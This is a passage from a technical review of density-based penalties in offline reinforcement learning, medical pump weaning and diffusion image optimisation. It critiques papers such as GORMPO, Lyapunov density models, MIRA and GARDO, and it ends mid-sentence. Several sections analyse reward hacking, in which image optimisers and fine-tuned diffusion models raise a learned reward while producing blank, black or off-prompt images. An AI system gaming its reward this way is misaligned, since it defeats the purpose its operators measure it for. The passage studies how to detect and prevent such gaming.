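The allowance can easily be large enough to make the guarantee almost useless. Tumay and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, and the density term in the allowance is $9{,}900\,C\,\epsilon_{\text{density}}$. With $C = 1$, an error of 0.02 in the log density, or 2% in the density, makes this term 198, while the full range of possible returns is 200.

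The researchers chose $\lambda$ from six values by running policies in the simulator, not by using the formula, and the chosen weights lay between 0.05 and 0.8. For rewards of at most one, the formula gives $\lambda = 99C$, so the theorem covers these weights only if $C$ is below about 0.01. The model would then have to be almost as accurate far from the data as near it.

The assumption about log density is the hardest to accept. Training makes an estimator accurate on average near the data, but the theorem requires a bound on the error at every state and action, including those that nobody has recorded. If the true density is zero somewhere and the estimator assigns it any positive value, the error in log density is infinite and no finite bound holds. Policy search also tends to find the points where the estimator overestimates the density.

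Tumay and colleagues argue that an expressive, fully trained estimator satisfies the assumption in practice, but they accept that nobody can verify this without knowing the true density. Their held-out results provide little support for it. On one robot, the average log density was about −258 under one estimator and +8 under another. They caution that such figures are not on a common scale, but if these two were, at least one estimator would be wrong by 133 or more on average.

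### Testing the estimators on shifted data

Kernel density estimation adds up Gaussian bumps centred on the nearest examples. RealNVP learns an invertible transformation that turns data into Gaussian noise and computes the density from how much the transformation stretches space. A neural ODE does the same with a continuous flow. The other two estimators, the variational autoencoder (VAE) and the diffusion model, give only a lower bound on the log density.

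To test detection, the researchers copied five recorded trajectories, added noise to every observation and action in the copies, and mixed them with the originals. They fixed the noise's standard deviation at 0.1 and varied its mean. A larger mean shifts the copies further from the data and makes them easier to detect. The researchers measured success by the probability that an estimator gives a random original a higher density than a random copy, and by classification accuracy at the threshold $\tau$.

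The benchmark used D4RL data from three simulated robots, with between 22% and 27.5% of the samples removed to leave a sparse region. The VAE did best on the half-cheetah, and RealNVP on the hopper and Walker2d. Diffusion was the least reliable at ranking original samples above altered copies, because it gave both almost the same likelihood. The neural ODE caught nearly all the altered copies but also rejected about half of the originals. Kernel density estimation ranked the samples well, but its accuracy was close to chance because of where the threshold fell, so a good ranking is not enough for a threshold penalty.

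A high average log density on held-out data doesn't guarantee good detection either. On the hopper, RealNVP averaged −258 but separated originals from copies best. A few extreme points can dominate an average log density while hardly affecting a ranking.

The test is also rather artificial because it shifts every coordinate by the same amount on average, whereas a faulty dynamics model may keep each coordinate in its normal range but break the relations between coordinates. Tumay and colleagues chose it because a controlled test on the model's own predictions was hard to arrange.

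Diffusion probably failed because its likelihood was only a coarse bound, computed from some of the noise levels. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model's denoising error. The method adds noise to an action, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result lies from the original. If the distance exceeds a chosen percentile of the distances for training data, the action counts as unfamiliar. On every D4RL robot data set tested, this detected unfamiliar actions better than a VAE's reconstruction error.

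Adding noise before denoising also avoids a flaw in the simpler denoising error that Boney and colleagues used, which can be zero midway between two clusters. Suppose all the data lie at −4 and +4, and the noise has a standard deviation of one. For a candidate at 0, the noise shifts the input to one side, and the denoiser usually moves it most of the way to the cluster on that side. The squared error then averages about 13, compared with almost zero for a candidate at +4.

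Wang and colleagues also exempt an unfamiliar action from the penalty if its predicted next state is familiar and has an estimated value at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action leads to. Over nine data sets, the average return was 91.6 with a uniform penalty and 93.2 with the full method, which also gives exempted actions a bonus. The gain is small, and the method relies on the dynamics model's predictions for unfamiliar actions, where the model is least reliable.

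### Returns on the benchmark

Tumay and colleagues added their penalty to two existing learners, MBPO and MOBILE. MBPO trains a policy on generated steps without an uncertainty penalty. MOBILE is stronger and already lowers its value estimates where several dynamics models disagree. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of returns over three runs.

| Robot | Learner | No density penalty | VAE | RealNVP | Diffusion | Neural ODE |
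|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | MBPO | 63.7 ± 8.2 | 89.9 ± 1.5 | 86.0 ± 8.3 | 85.7 ± 4.2 | 80.3 ± 13.7 |
| Half-cheetah | MOBILE | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 106.0 ± 0.5 | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 103.0 ± 1.4 | 104.8 ± 0.4 |
| Hopper | MOBILE | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 113.0 ± 0.5 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 113.0 ± 0.6 | 112.9 ± 0.6 |
| Walker2d | MOBILE | 116.0 ± 2.4 | 117.0 ± 4.3 | 118.0 ± 2.7 | 117.0 ± 4.5 | 49.2 ± 40.7 |

With MBPO, every version scored below 15 on the hopper and Walker2d. Episodes on these two robots vary greatly in length, and Tumay and colleagues attribute the failures to compounding model errors and wrong predictions of when an episode ends. With MOBILE, kernel density estimation left the hopper's score at 95.2 and brought Walker2d's to 117.0.

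The clearest benefit is on the half-cheetah with MBPO, where the best penalty raised the return by 26 points, or 41%. Diffusion, the worst detector, raised it by 22 points, so most of the improvement came from having a penalty at all. The differences between estimators are small compared with the variation between runs.

The wide spread between runs makes the hopper result less impressive. An average of 95.2 with a standard deviation of 24.5 is about what two good runs and one poor run would give. If each run had a one-in-three chance of going badly, a penalty with no effect would still get three good runs about 30% of the time. RealNVP's apparent failure on the hopper could also be due to one bad run.

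On Walker2d, the neural ODE cut the return by more than half, and returns varied widely between runs (standard deviation 40.7). Tumay and colleagues link this to a penalty that fluctuated during training. The neural ODE had one of the highest average log densities on held-out Walker2d data, so that measure did not predict the poor return.

Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally gives better policies, except on the hopper. The evidence is thin. The best detector also had the highest return on the half-cheetah and Walker2d, but on Walker2d with MOBILE it led three other estimators by only one point.

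### Weaning patients off a heart pump

The medical task concerns patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot supply enough blood to their organs. A pump supports the heart at one of eight levels, and doctors try to lower the level as the patient recovers. Few of the 379 patients in the data were unstable at a low level of support, so the data are sparse where a mistake would be most dangerous.

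The researchers judged policies by the patient's stability, a weaning score for lowering support while the patient is stable, and the number of abrupt changes to the pump. The neural ODE, the best detector here, gave the greatest stability and the fewest abrupt changes among the GORMPO variants, while RealNVP had the highest weaning score of all the methods tested. The VAE and diffusion penalties stayed at zero throughout training, and the policies trained with them kept patients less stable.

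No method did best on all three measures. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) introduced an earlier method for the same task, using kernel density estimation. That method made the fewest abrupt changes but had a low weaning score.

All these results come from a simulator that is a learned model of patients. Its predictions are least certain for the rare combinations that a new policy might produce, so a policy could do well by exploiting the simulator's errors. Tumay and colleagues accept that testing in simulation limits what they can conclude about safety for real patients. One of them works for the pump's manufacturer, which also supported the research.

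### How an uninformative penalty can help

Diffusion's good return on the hopper (113.0, with MOBILE) needs an explanation if its likelihoods barely separate familiar data from unfamiliar data. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the likelihoods were so low that the penalty was close to its maximum almost everywhere. However, the penalties they plotted came from runs with MBPO, not MOBILE.

If the penalty is exactly $\lambda$ at every generated step, it cannot favour one generated outcome over another. If all the training steps were generated and episodes never ended, subtracting it from each reward would leave the best policy unchanged. But GORMPO penalises only rewards that the model predicts, and learners of this type also train on some recorded steps (5% of each batch with MBPO). A constant penalty therefore makes recorded experience look better than generated experience. With the weight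 of 0.5 that the researchers used for diffusion with MOBILE, it lowers the estimated value of a long generated future by up to 50. The learner would then tend to choose actions that worked in the recordings.

This amounts to distrusting the model in general, without knowing where it is wrong. It can help when the model is unreliable nearly everywhere, but it can also reduce returns. On a different hopper data set, recorded from a partly trained policy, MOBILE's published return is 107.0, and adding the diffusion penalty gave 93.6.

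A higher return is therefore weak evidence that a density estimate is informative. A fairer test would replace the penalty at each step with its average over all steps and train again. Any advantage of the original penalty over this constant one would come from its information about where the data are. Tumay and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results do not show how much of the benefit, if any, depends on density.

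### The lowest density still to come

A planner that applies a density estimate one step at a time can go wrong even if the estimate is perfect. For example, a car may be on a familiar stretch of road but already going too fast for the next bend. Its current state is common in the training data, but every available action leads to states that are rare in it.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this by replacing the density at the current step with the lowest density still to come. For a state $s_0$ and an action $a_0$, they define

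$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \dots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; -\log P(s_t, a_t),$$

where $P$ is the density of the training data. The inner maximum picks out the least familiar moment of the whole future, and the outer minimum assumes that the controller steers as well as it can to avoid such moments. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point.

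By the definition of $G$, if $G(s_0,a_0) \le -\log c$, some sequence of later actions keeps the density at or above $c$ forever. A controller that only takes actions meeting this limit will always have another such action available.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the need for it with an agent that moves along the integers, earns more reward for moving right, and plans three steps ahead. The data contain steps to the right from 0, 1 and 2, steps to the left from 0, −1 and −2, and only staying still at −3, each with probability 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is divided equally among 100 different actions at +3, so each has probability 1/800.

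If the planner requires a probability of at least 1/8 for each of its three steps, it can go right and collect the reward. After the first step, no actions in the data lead back, and the agent ends up at +3, where every action is rare. The value of $G$ at the start is $\log 800 \approx 6.7$ for going right and $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ for going left, so a limit on $G$ prevents the mistake at the first step. Planning further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because a long enough corridor causes the same mistake for any finite horizon.

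To compute $G$, Kang and colleagues start from $E(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$ and repeatedly apply

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big\{E(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(s',a')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Each round looks one step further ahead. The update resembles the usual one for learning long-run value, except that it takes the worst step where the usual one adds up rewards. GORMPO's value estimates also look ahead, since they include the penalties on later steps. But they add those penalties up, and the tanh caps each one, so enough reward can pay for a brief visit to a region with no data. A limit on $G$ does not allow that trade.

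The experiments used a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient who needs insulin. The limit on $G$ gave better results on all three tasks than a limit on density, a limit on ensemble disagreement or no limit. The results depended heavily on the threshold. The hopper fell over with a loose limit, stood still with a strict one and reached its goal with one in between.

Two features of the experiments favoured the new method. First, the planner looked only one step ahead, the setting where an ordinary density limit takes least account of later states. Second, for the hopper and the lander, the researchers assigned a very low density by hand to states where an episode ended early, and used these labels to train $G$. The ordinary density limit was apparently set without them, so some of the new method's advantage may come from the failure labels.

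Learning $G$ from data brings back estimation error. Kang and colleagues' main error bound again assumes that the log density is accurate to within a fixed amount everywhere, although an appendix allows exceptions in a small fraction of the space. If the method discounts the future, the guarantee also weakens exponentially with time.

Later work on *latent safety filters* applies a similar look-ahead to the compressed internal states of a world model. These filters override an action if the model predicts that failure will become unavoidable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a case where a robot left the familiar region and the model predicted a sudden jump from the edge of failure to a safe state, so the filter did not detect the danger. More data about failures may not solve this. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety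 Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same compressed representation, so the filter must treat them alike.

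## High density and realism in generated images

Most of the penalties described so far treat points with higher density as safer. This works fairly well for a simulated robot, whose posture and controls can be described with a few dozen numbers. But a 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608 numbers, and the images with the highest density under a good model look nothing like its training data.

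### Why samples avoid the densest point

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has log density $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is densest at the centre. Each squared coordinate of a random sample averages 1, so $\|x\|^2$ averages 1,000 and the log density averages 500 nats below its value at the centre. The density at the centre is therefore about $10^{217}$ times higher than at a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample falls less than half the typical distance from the centre is below 1 in $10^{138}$.

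Samples lie far from the centre because volume grows rapidly with distance. A thin shell at distance $r$ from the centre has a volume proportional to $r^{999}$, while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$. The product peaks sharply at $r \approx 31.6$, and nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34 units from the centre. This shell is the *typical set*, the region that contains nearly all the probability, and it excludes the centre, where the density is highest.

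The log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22, so the log density at the centre is about 22 standard deviations above the average. In $d$ dimensions, the gap is $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations, which is only 3.5 for the 25 numbers that describe one step of the half-cheetah but more than 300 for the colour image.

With a penalty based on $\alpha \log p(x)$, the optimiser gains $500\alpha$ by moving from a typical sample to the centre. A planner that follows the score also moves towards the centre, because the score at a typical sample has length 31.6 and points straight inwards. For images, the centre of such a Gaussian would be the average of all the training images, which is a blur.

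### What the densest images look like

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, using a denoiser trained at many noise levels. One standard sampler follows

$$dx = \big[f(t)\,x - g(t)^2\, \nabla \log p_t(x)\big]\,dt + g(t)\,dW,$$

with time running backwards from noise to image. The noise schedule fixes $f$ and $g$, and the last term adds a little fresh noise at each step.

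In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the densest images by running this sampler down to a chosen noise level and then dropping the last term. The image then keeps moving towards denser regions, with no fresh noise to push it away. If the data are Gaussian, this finds the most probable original of the noisy image, apart from a tiny error. For other data it is an approximation, used because following the most probable image exactly would take at least 6,000 times as much computation per step for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and about 400,000 times as much at 256 by 256.

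The shortcut still produced images with far higher density than ordinary sampling does. The table gives the average negative log density in bits per dimension, so lower figures mean higher density. The figures can be negative because a density can exceed one.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest setting of the search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4.44 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
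| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |
| Faces, 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |

For the faces, the gap is about 680,000 nats per image. On CIFAR-10, the researchers completed the same noisy image 512 times with the ordinary sampler, and no completion had as high a density as the one their search found.

The appearance of the images depended on when the fresh noise stopped. Stopping it early, at a high noise level, gave blank images. Stopping it at a moderate level gave cartoon drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and stopping it late gave blurred photographs. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which runs diffusion on a compressed representation of the image instead of on pixels, showed the same pattern, so this kind of compression does not remove the problem.

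In a second experiment, Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 test photographs of faces to six different degrees. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. They measured the amount of information in each image by the size of its compressed PNG file. Across all 1,344 images, blurred and unblurred, smaller files had higher log density, and file size accounted for about 94% of the variation in log density (a correlation of 0.97 in magnitude). The correlation would probably be weaker for unaltered photographs alone, since heavy blurring stretches the range of both quantities.

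Karczewski and colleagues explain the link by the number of ways in which an image can vary locally. Suppose that the images near $x$ vary in only $k$ of the $D$ possible directions, and that noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ smooths the density. If $q(x)$ is the density along the $k$ directions, then

$$\log p_\sigma(x) \approx \log q(x) - \frac{D-k}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

At $\sigma = 0.01$, each direction in which an image can no longer vary adds about 3.7 nats to its log-density, apart from any change in $q$. A photograph of a face has thousands of small details that could have been slightly different, such as strands of hair and pores. A cartoon has few such details, so its probability is concentrated in a much smaller volume. Cartoons can therefore have extremely high density and still be so rare that the sampler never produces one.

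These densities come from the model's learned score, which may be inaccurate for images the sampler never reaches. But models that compute exact likelihoods also assign higher likelihoods to simple images.

### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Researchers first encountered the problem when they tried to use generative models to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an invertible network that gives exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.39, so the model gave the unfamiliar images a log density about 2,300 nats higher on average.

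The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with models trained on celebrities' faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, had the same problem. The whole distribution of likelihoods shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the effect, which persisted throughout training. It did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

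For one simplified type of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the gap depends on the means and variances of the two data sets and on the curvature of the model's log density. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, suppose a second data set has the same mean as the first but half the variance. Its samples lie about 22 units from the centre, well inside the typical shell at 31.6, and the two groups hardly ever overlap. Under the first model, however, these samples have an average log density of −250 relative to the centre, compared with −500 for the data the model was fitted to. A model fitted to the narrower data would give the wider data −1,000 and its own −500, correctly marking the wider data as unfamiliar. House numbers correspond to the narrower data because they vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs around a similar average.

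Diffusion models' likelihood estimates are also a poor guide to how typical an image is. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) found that, for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, these estimates correlated poorly with two standard measures of how densely similar images surround a given image. The paper also computed exact likelihoods with DenseFlow, a strong flow model. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower means more likely, was 3.4 for real ImageNet photographs, 2.5 for artistic renditions and 1.2 for sketches, although sketches are rare in ImageNet. A penalty on low density would therefore push an image optimiser towards sketches.

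Better generative models will not necessarily fix this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a 2025 paper, starts with a Gaussian model that fits its data well and gradually replaces its covariance with a cruder one. As the fit worsens, the model gets steadily better at detecting unfamiliar data. Among RealNVP models of various sizes trained on faces, generative quality was not strongly associated with the ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. Diffusion likelihoods also detected unfamiliar data poorly in offline reinforcement learning.

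The problem seems to be much milder outside images. A 2026 paper is titled *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* Tables and the records of most simulated robots usually have far fewer columns than an image has pixels. This may partly explain why density penalties could help in robot planning despite the problem.

### Thresholds and two-sided penalties

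One remedy is to stop rewarding density above a certain level. A threshold penalty, such as the one in GORMPO, is zero for a candidate that is at least as dense as nearly all the training data. A *two-sided* penalty also penalises excessive density. Typicality tests, which some of the researchers who found the paradox proposed in 2019, use this idea. They check whether an input's log density is close to the average for real data instead of whether it is high.

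The table applies both remedies to the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian. The threshold is about −553 relative to the centre, chosen so that 1% of samples fall below it. The two-sided version adds an upper limit of about −449, which 1% of samples exceed.

| Candidate | Log density relative to the centre | Threshold | Two-sided limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | passes | fails |
| Typical draw with half the variance | −250 | passes | fails |
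| Typical sample | −500 | passes | passes |
| 31.6 units along one axis, zero elsewhere | −500 | passes | passes |
| Twice the typical distance from the centre | −2,000 | fails | fails |

The threshold removes the incentive to produce blurred images but does not stop an optimiser from producing them. If the reward model gives flat colours high scores, a blank image incurs no penalty. The two-sided penalty does penalise the blank image, but it accepts the fourth candidate, whose first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, because the lack of variation in the other 999 coordinates exactly compensates. An optimiser could do the same with an image, for example by drawing a cartoon and adding enough pixel noise to lower its density to the usual level.

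*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections that try to remove the effect of simplicity. Likelihood ratios compare the model with a second one that captures only background statistics. Complexity corrections use the size of the compressed file to offset the likelihood of simple images. Likelihood regret measures how much an image's likelihood would rise if part of the model were refitted to that image. WAIC combines the likelihoods from an ensemble. All of these, the paper notes, reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps the responses of many parts of the model, but it evaluates batches of inputs, whereas an optimiser needs a penalty for each candidate.

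*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) describes a method that perturbs an image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, then computes its likelihood. This restores the expected ordering, in which familiar images receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones, even when the flow model receives only noise in place of the image. The comparison with the stored images therefore seems to account for most of the detection, with the likelihood measuring how much noise the method added.

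A more promising approach is to measure density in a space that reflects an image's content. Sehwag and colleagues took the internal features of an image classifier and fitted a Gaussian to them for each class. Images that were improbable under this Gaussian looked unusual to people, and other measures of neighbourhood density gave similar results. To generate such rare images, they steered a diffusion model towards low feature density. Strong steering produced unrealistic images, because a badly drawn zebra is as improbable as a rare one. They had to add a separate measure of realism, from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. They also warn that feature density has weaknesses. For instance, it can sometimes change a great deal when the background is removed.

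### An early denoising prior for images

Three years before Boney and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder in robot planning, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used one to optimise images. They wanted pictures that an image classifier would assign confidently to a chosen class $y$. Optimising the classifier's output alone gives unrecognisable "fooling" images, so they repeatedly applied the update

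$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(x_t) - x_t\big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

Here $R$ is the denoiser. Its correction moves the picture towards realistic images in general, the middle term moves it towards the chosen class, and the last term adds random noise for variety. The noise also helps keep the image typical. In the Gaussian example, noise of the right size balances the inward pull of the score at a distance of 31.6 from the centre. Without noise, the image would drift to the centre.

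The denoiser modelled images poorly when applied directly to pixels, and the search explored slowly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied it to the 4,096 features that a classifier computes near its output, and used a generator network to turn features back into pictures. A simple denoiser of the features helped the search to explore, but the pictures were still poor and looked much like those from the same generator without a learned prior. The best results came from a version that treated the generator and feature extractor together as the denoiser and was trained without added noise. Without that noise, the correction is no longer exactly related to the score. The generator had learned to produce only realistic pictures, so much of the realism probably came from it rather than from the density term.

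### Optimising the input noise

Later methods optimise the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, leaving the model unchanged. The optimiser generates an image from noise $z$, scores it with a reward model and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent. Some results are unrealistic even though every candidate passes through the generator. When Zhai, Singh and colleagues asked for a picture of a fly with a high aesthetic rating, a leading method, direct noise optimisation (DNO), returned a highly rated image with no fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost black images and left out the white cat in the prompt. Both are examples of *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the real quality falls.

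DNO already includes a penalty that keeps $z$ similar to ordinary Gaussian noise. Such a penalty misses changes concentrated in a few directions. If the reward depends mainly on one direction in a 1,000-dimensional $z$, moving five standard deviations along it changes the log density of $z$ by about 12 nats. This change would not stand out, because the log density of ordinary samples has a standard deviation of 22 nats.

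In *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the researchers argue that the penalty has to apply to the images. Their pictures of the effect are persuasive, with tiny changes to the noise producing markedly different images from the same prompt. Their proof is weaker. It uses a one-dimensional process, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the network and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the outputs from $z_1$ and $z_2$, measured by the KL divergence (the average log ratio between the two probabilities, over samples from the first), is

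$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

After many steps, the factor in front approaches $(\theta^2-1)/2\sigma^2$. This value grows without bound as $\theta$ increases, so no single limit on the noise is safe for all models. But the factor is fixed for any given model, so in this example a tight enough limit on the noise does keep the outputs close.

MIRA adds to the negative reward a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the images that the new noise and the original noise $z_0$ can produce. That divergence is impractical to compute, so the program substitutes a difference between score lengths:

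$$L(z) = -r(x_0) + \beta\,\big[S(z_0) - S(z)\big], \qquad S(z) = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\, \|s(x_t)\|^2,$$

where $r(x_0)$ is the reward for the final image, $x_t$ are the noisy images along the way and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the fresh noise at each step.

Zhai and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the names of 45 animals as prompts. The table gives average rewards, with the best of 50 ordinary images for comparison.

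| Method | Aesthetic rating | Brightness | Darkness | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.37 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.64 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 5 |

In a study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's aesthetic images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. MIRA's images were also closer to the unoptimised model's, with a distance of 0.063 on a standard measure compared with 0.281 for DNO. On the larger SDXL model, people preferred MIRA to DNO in only 55.75% of comparisons. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version, they preferred MIRA to another noise optimiser, ReNO, in 63.35% of comparisons.

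MIRA avoids DNO's failures, but on the aesthetic reward it does so largely by optimising very little. It achieves about 8% of DNO's gain in the rating, and picking the best of 50 ordinary images achieves more in a third of the time. The volunteers compared the two methods after the same number of steps, when DNO's reward was far higher. Stopping DNO early, at MIRA's level of reward, might have given equally good images. MIRA's results on brightness and darkness are more impressive, because it keeps about 85% of DNO's gain. Zhai and colleagues also report many wins with GPT-4o as the judge, but they instructed it to avoid saturated, black and white images, which favours MIRA.

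### What MIRA's penalty measures

The program computes $S(z_0)$ once, at the start, so the only part of the penalty that affects the optimiser is $-\beta S(z)$. This term is a bonus for longer score vectors, whereas the denoising error that Boney and colleagues used penalises them. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the squared length of the score is zero at the centre, 1,000 at a typical sample and 4,000 at twice the typical distance. MIRA's bonus therefore drives candidates away from the centre without limit, while a denoising-error penalty draws them towards it.

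The appendix of the paper derives the formula in four steps.

1. The divergence between two sets of final images cannot exceed the divergence between the whole denoising sequences that produced them.
2. Each denoising step draws $x_t$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(x_{t+1})$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The log probability of a sequence is therefore a constant minus the sum of $\|x_t - \mu(x_{t+1})\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$.
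3. The score of that Gaussian is $-(x_t-\mu(x_{t+1}))/\sigma_t^2$, so each term in the sum equals $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2/2$.
4. The score of a single step has about the same length as the score of $x_t$ given only the starting noise.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth is exact only at the first denoising step, where the preceding state is the starting noise. In practice the program uses a different quantity, the diffusion network's output, which estimates the score of noisy images in general.

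The penalty has an effect only because of the substitution. With the exact single-step scores, $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ averages the number of dimensions at every step, whatever the starting noise, so $S(z_0)$ and $S(z)$ would have the same average and the penalty would average zero. Two sequences from different starting noise follow the same rules after the first step, so the exact divergence between them is just $\|\mu(z)-\mu(z_0)\|^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the first step's fresh noise. Penalising this divergence would limit changes to the input noise, measured after one denoising step, which resembles the kind of constraint that the paper rejects.

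The experiments depart further from the theory because they optimise the fresh noise at every step as well as the starting noise. If all the noise is fixed, the image is fully determined, and the KL divergence between two different images is then infinite.

So the formula does not approximate a KL divergence in general, and typicality is a plausible alternative explanation for its success. DNO's failures are mostly images that have lost detail, such as black, white or oversaturated ones, and these tend to lie in very dense regions where the score has a small norm. A bonus for large score norms would push the optimiser away from them. MIRA would then be the half of a two-sided penalty that penalises excessive density.

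The choice of tests fits this explanation, since brightness, darkness and small file size, which the paper uses to test a variant of the method, all reward simple images. A reward that favoured grain or clutter would be a much harder test, because unfamiliar textures can have scores with large norms and MIRA's bonus might encourage them. A truly two-sided version would penalise any departure of $S(z)$ from its usual value.

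### The cost of penalising every image

Changing the model's weights by reinforcement learning is another way to optimise images. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on a family of methods that generate a group of images for each prompt and make the above-average ones more probable. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty on divergence from the base model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, measured the drawbacks of this penalty.

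Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3 is a learned model of human preference that was not used in the training, and diversity measures how much images generated from the same prompt differ.

| Training for 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
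| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The uniform penalty preserved quality but reduced the GenEval score by 14 points. When the reward was for accurate lettering, the penalty reduced the score by 6 or 7 points after 600 steps. He and colleagues argue that much of this loss is unnecessary, because only images with falsely high rewards need a penalty.

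GARDO identifies these images with two other reward models. It ranks each image within its batch by the reward being optimised, subtracts the image's average rank under the other two models, and applies the KL penalty only where the difference is large, which is about 10% of the images. It also replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained when the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. It gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

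The selection thus depends on disagreement between reward models and does not use density, so the model can move far from its training data where the rewards agree. In one test, He and colleagues trained the model to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, and the model trained with GARDO succeeded 38% of the time. Training without a KL penalty gave 28%. A weaker uniform KL penalty gave about the same (27%), but a strong one gave only 9%, so a KL penalty hinders new abilities only if it is strong.

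The protection is incomplete. GARDO's HPSv3 score on the GenEval task is lower than the base model's. The paper describes five quality measures as unseen, but two of them are the models that select images for the penalty. Replacing the reference model also allows gradual drift, as happens when a robot's new trajectories are added to the data that define what is familiar. On the lettering task, HPSv3 fell from 9.75 after 600 steps to 9.51 after 1,400.

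Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, suspect that a uniform KL penalty only delays reward hacking. At similar rewards, images from runs with and without the penalty had similar flaws, such as missing backgrounds and repeated templates. They recommend stopping training early, because training on several rewards at once also only delayed the flaws. GARDO's results suggest that a selective method can do more than delay reward hacking. At the same GenEval score of 0.95, its images scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 6.73 for the unpenalised model.

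## Penalising, limiting and sampling

The KL penalty in image training compares two distributions of images, whereas the penalty in robot planning lowers the value of a single plan. The difference matters when the surrogate is badly wrong about a few rare candidates. A designer who has a density $p(x)$ and a predicted reward $G(x)$ can combine them in three ways:

- subtract a penalty, and choose the $x$ that maximises $G(x) + \alpha \log p(x)$;
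- set a limit, and choose the $x$ that maximises $G(x)$ among those with $p(x) \ge c$;
- sample, and draw $x$ at random from the reweighted distribution $\pi^*(x) = p(x)\,e^{G(x)/\alpha}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{G(x)/\alpha}$ over $p$.

The reweighted distribution is densest exactly where the penalised objective is highest, since its logarithm is that objective divided by $\alpha$, plus a constant. But a sampler seldom returns the densest point. It is also the best possible answer to a KL penalty. For any distribution $\pi$,

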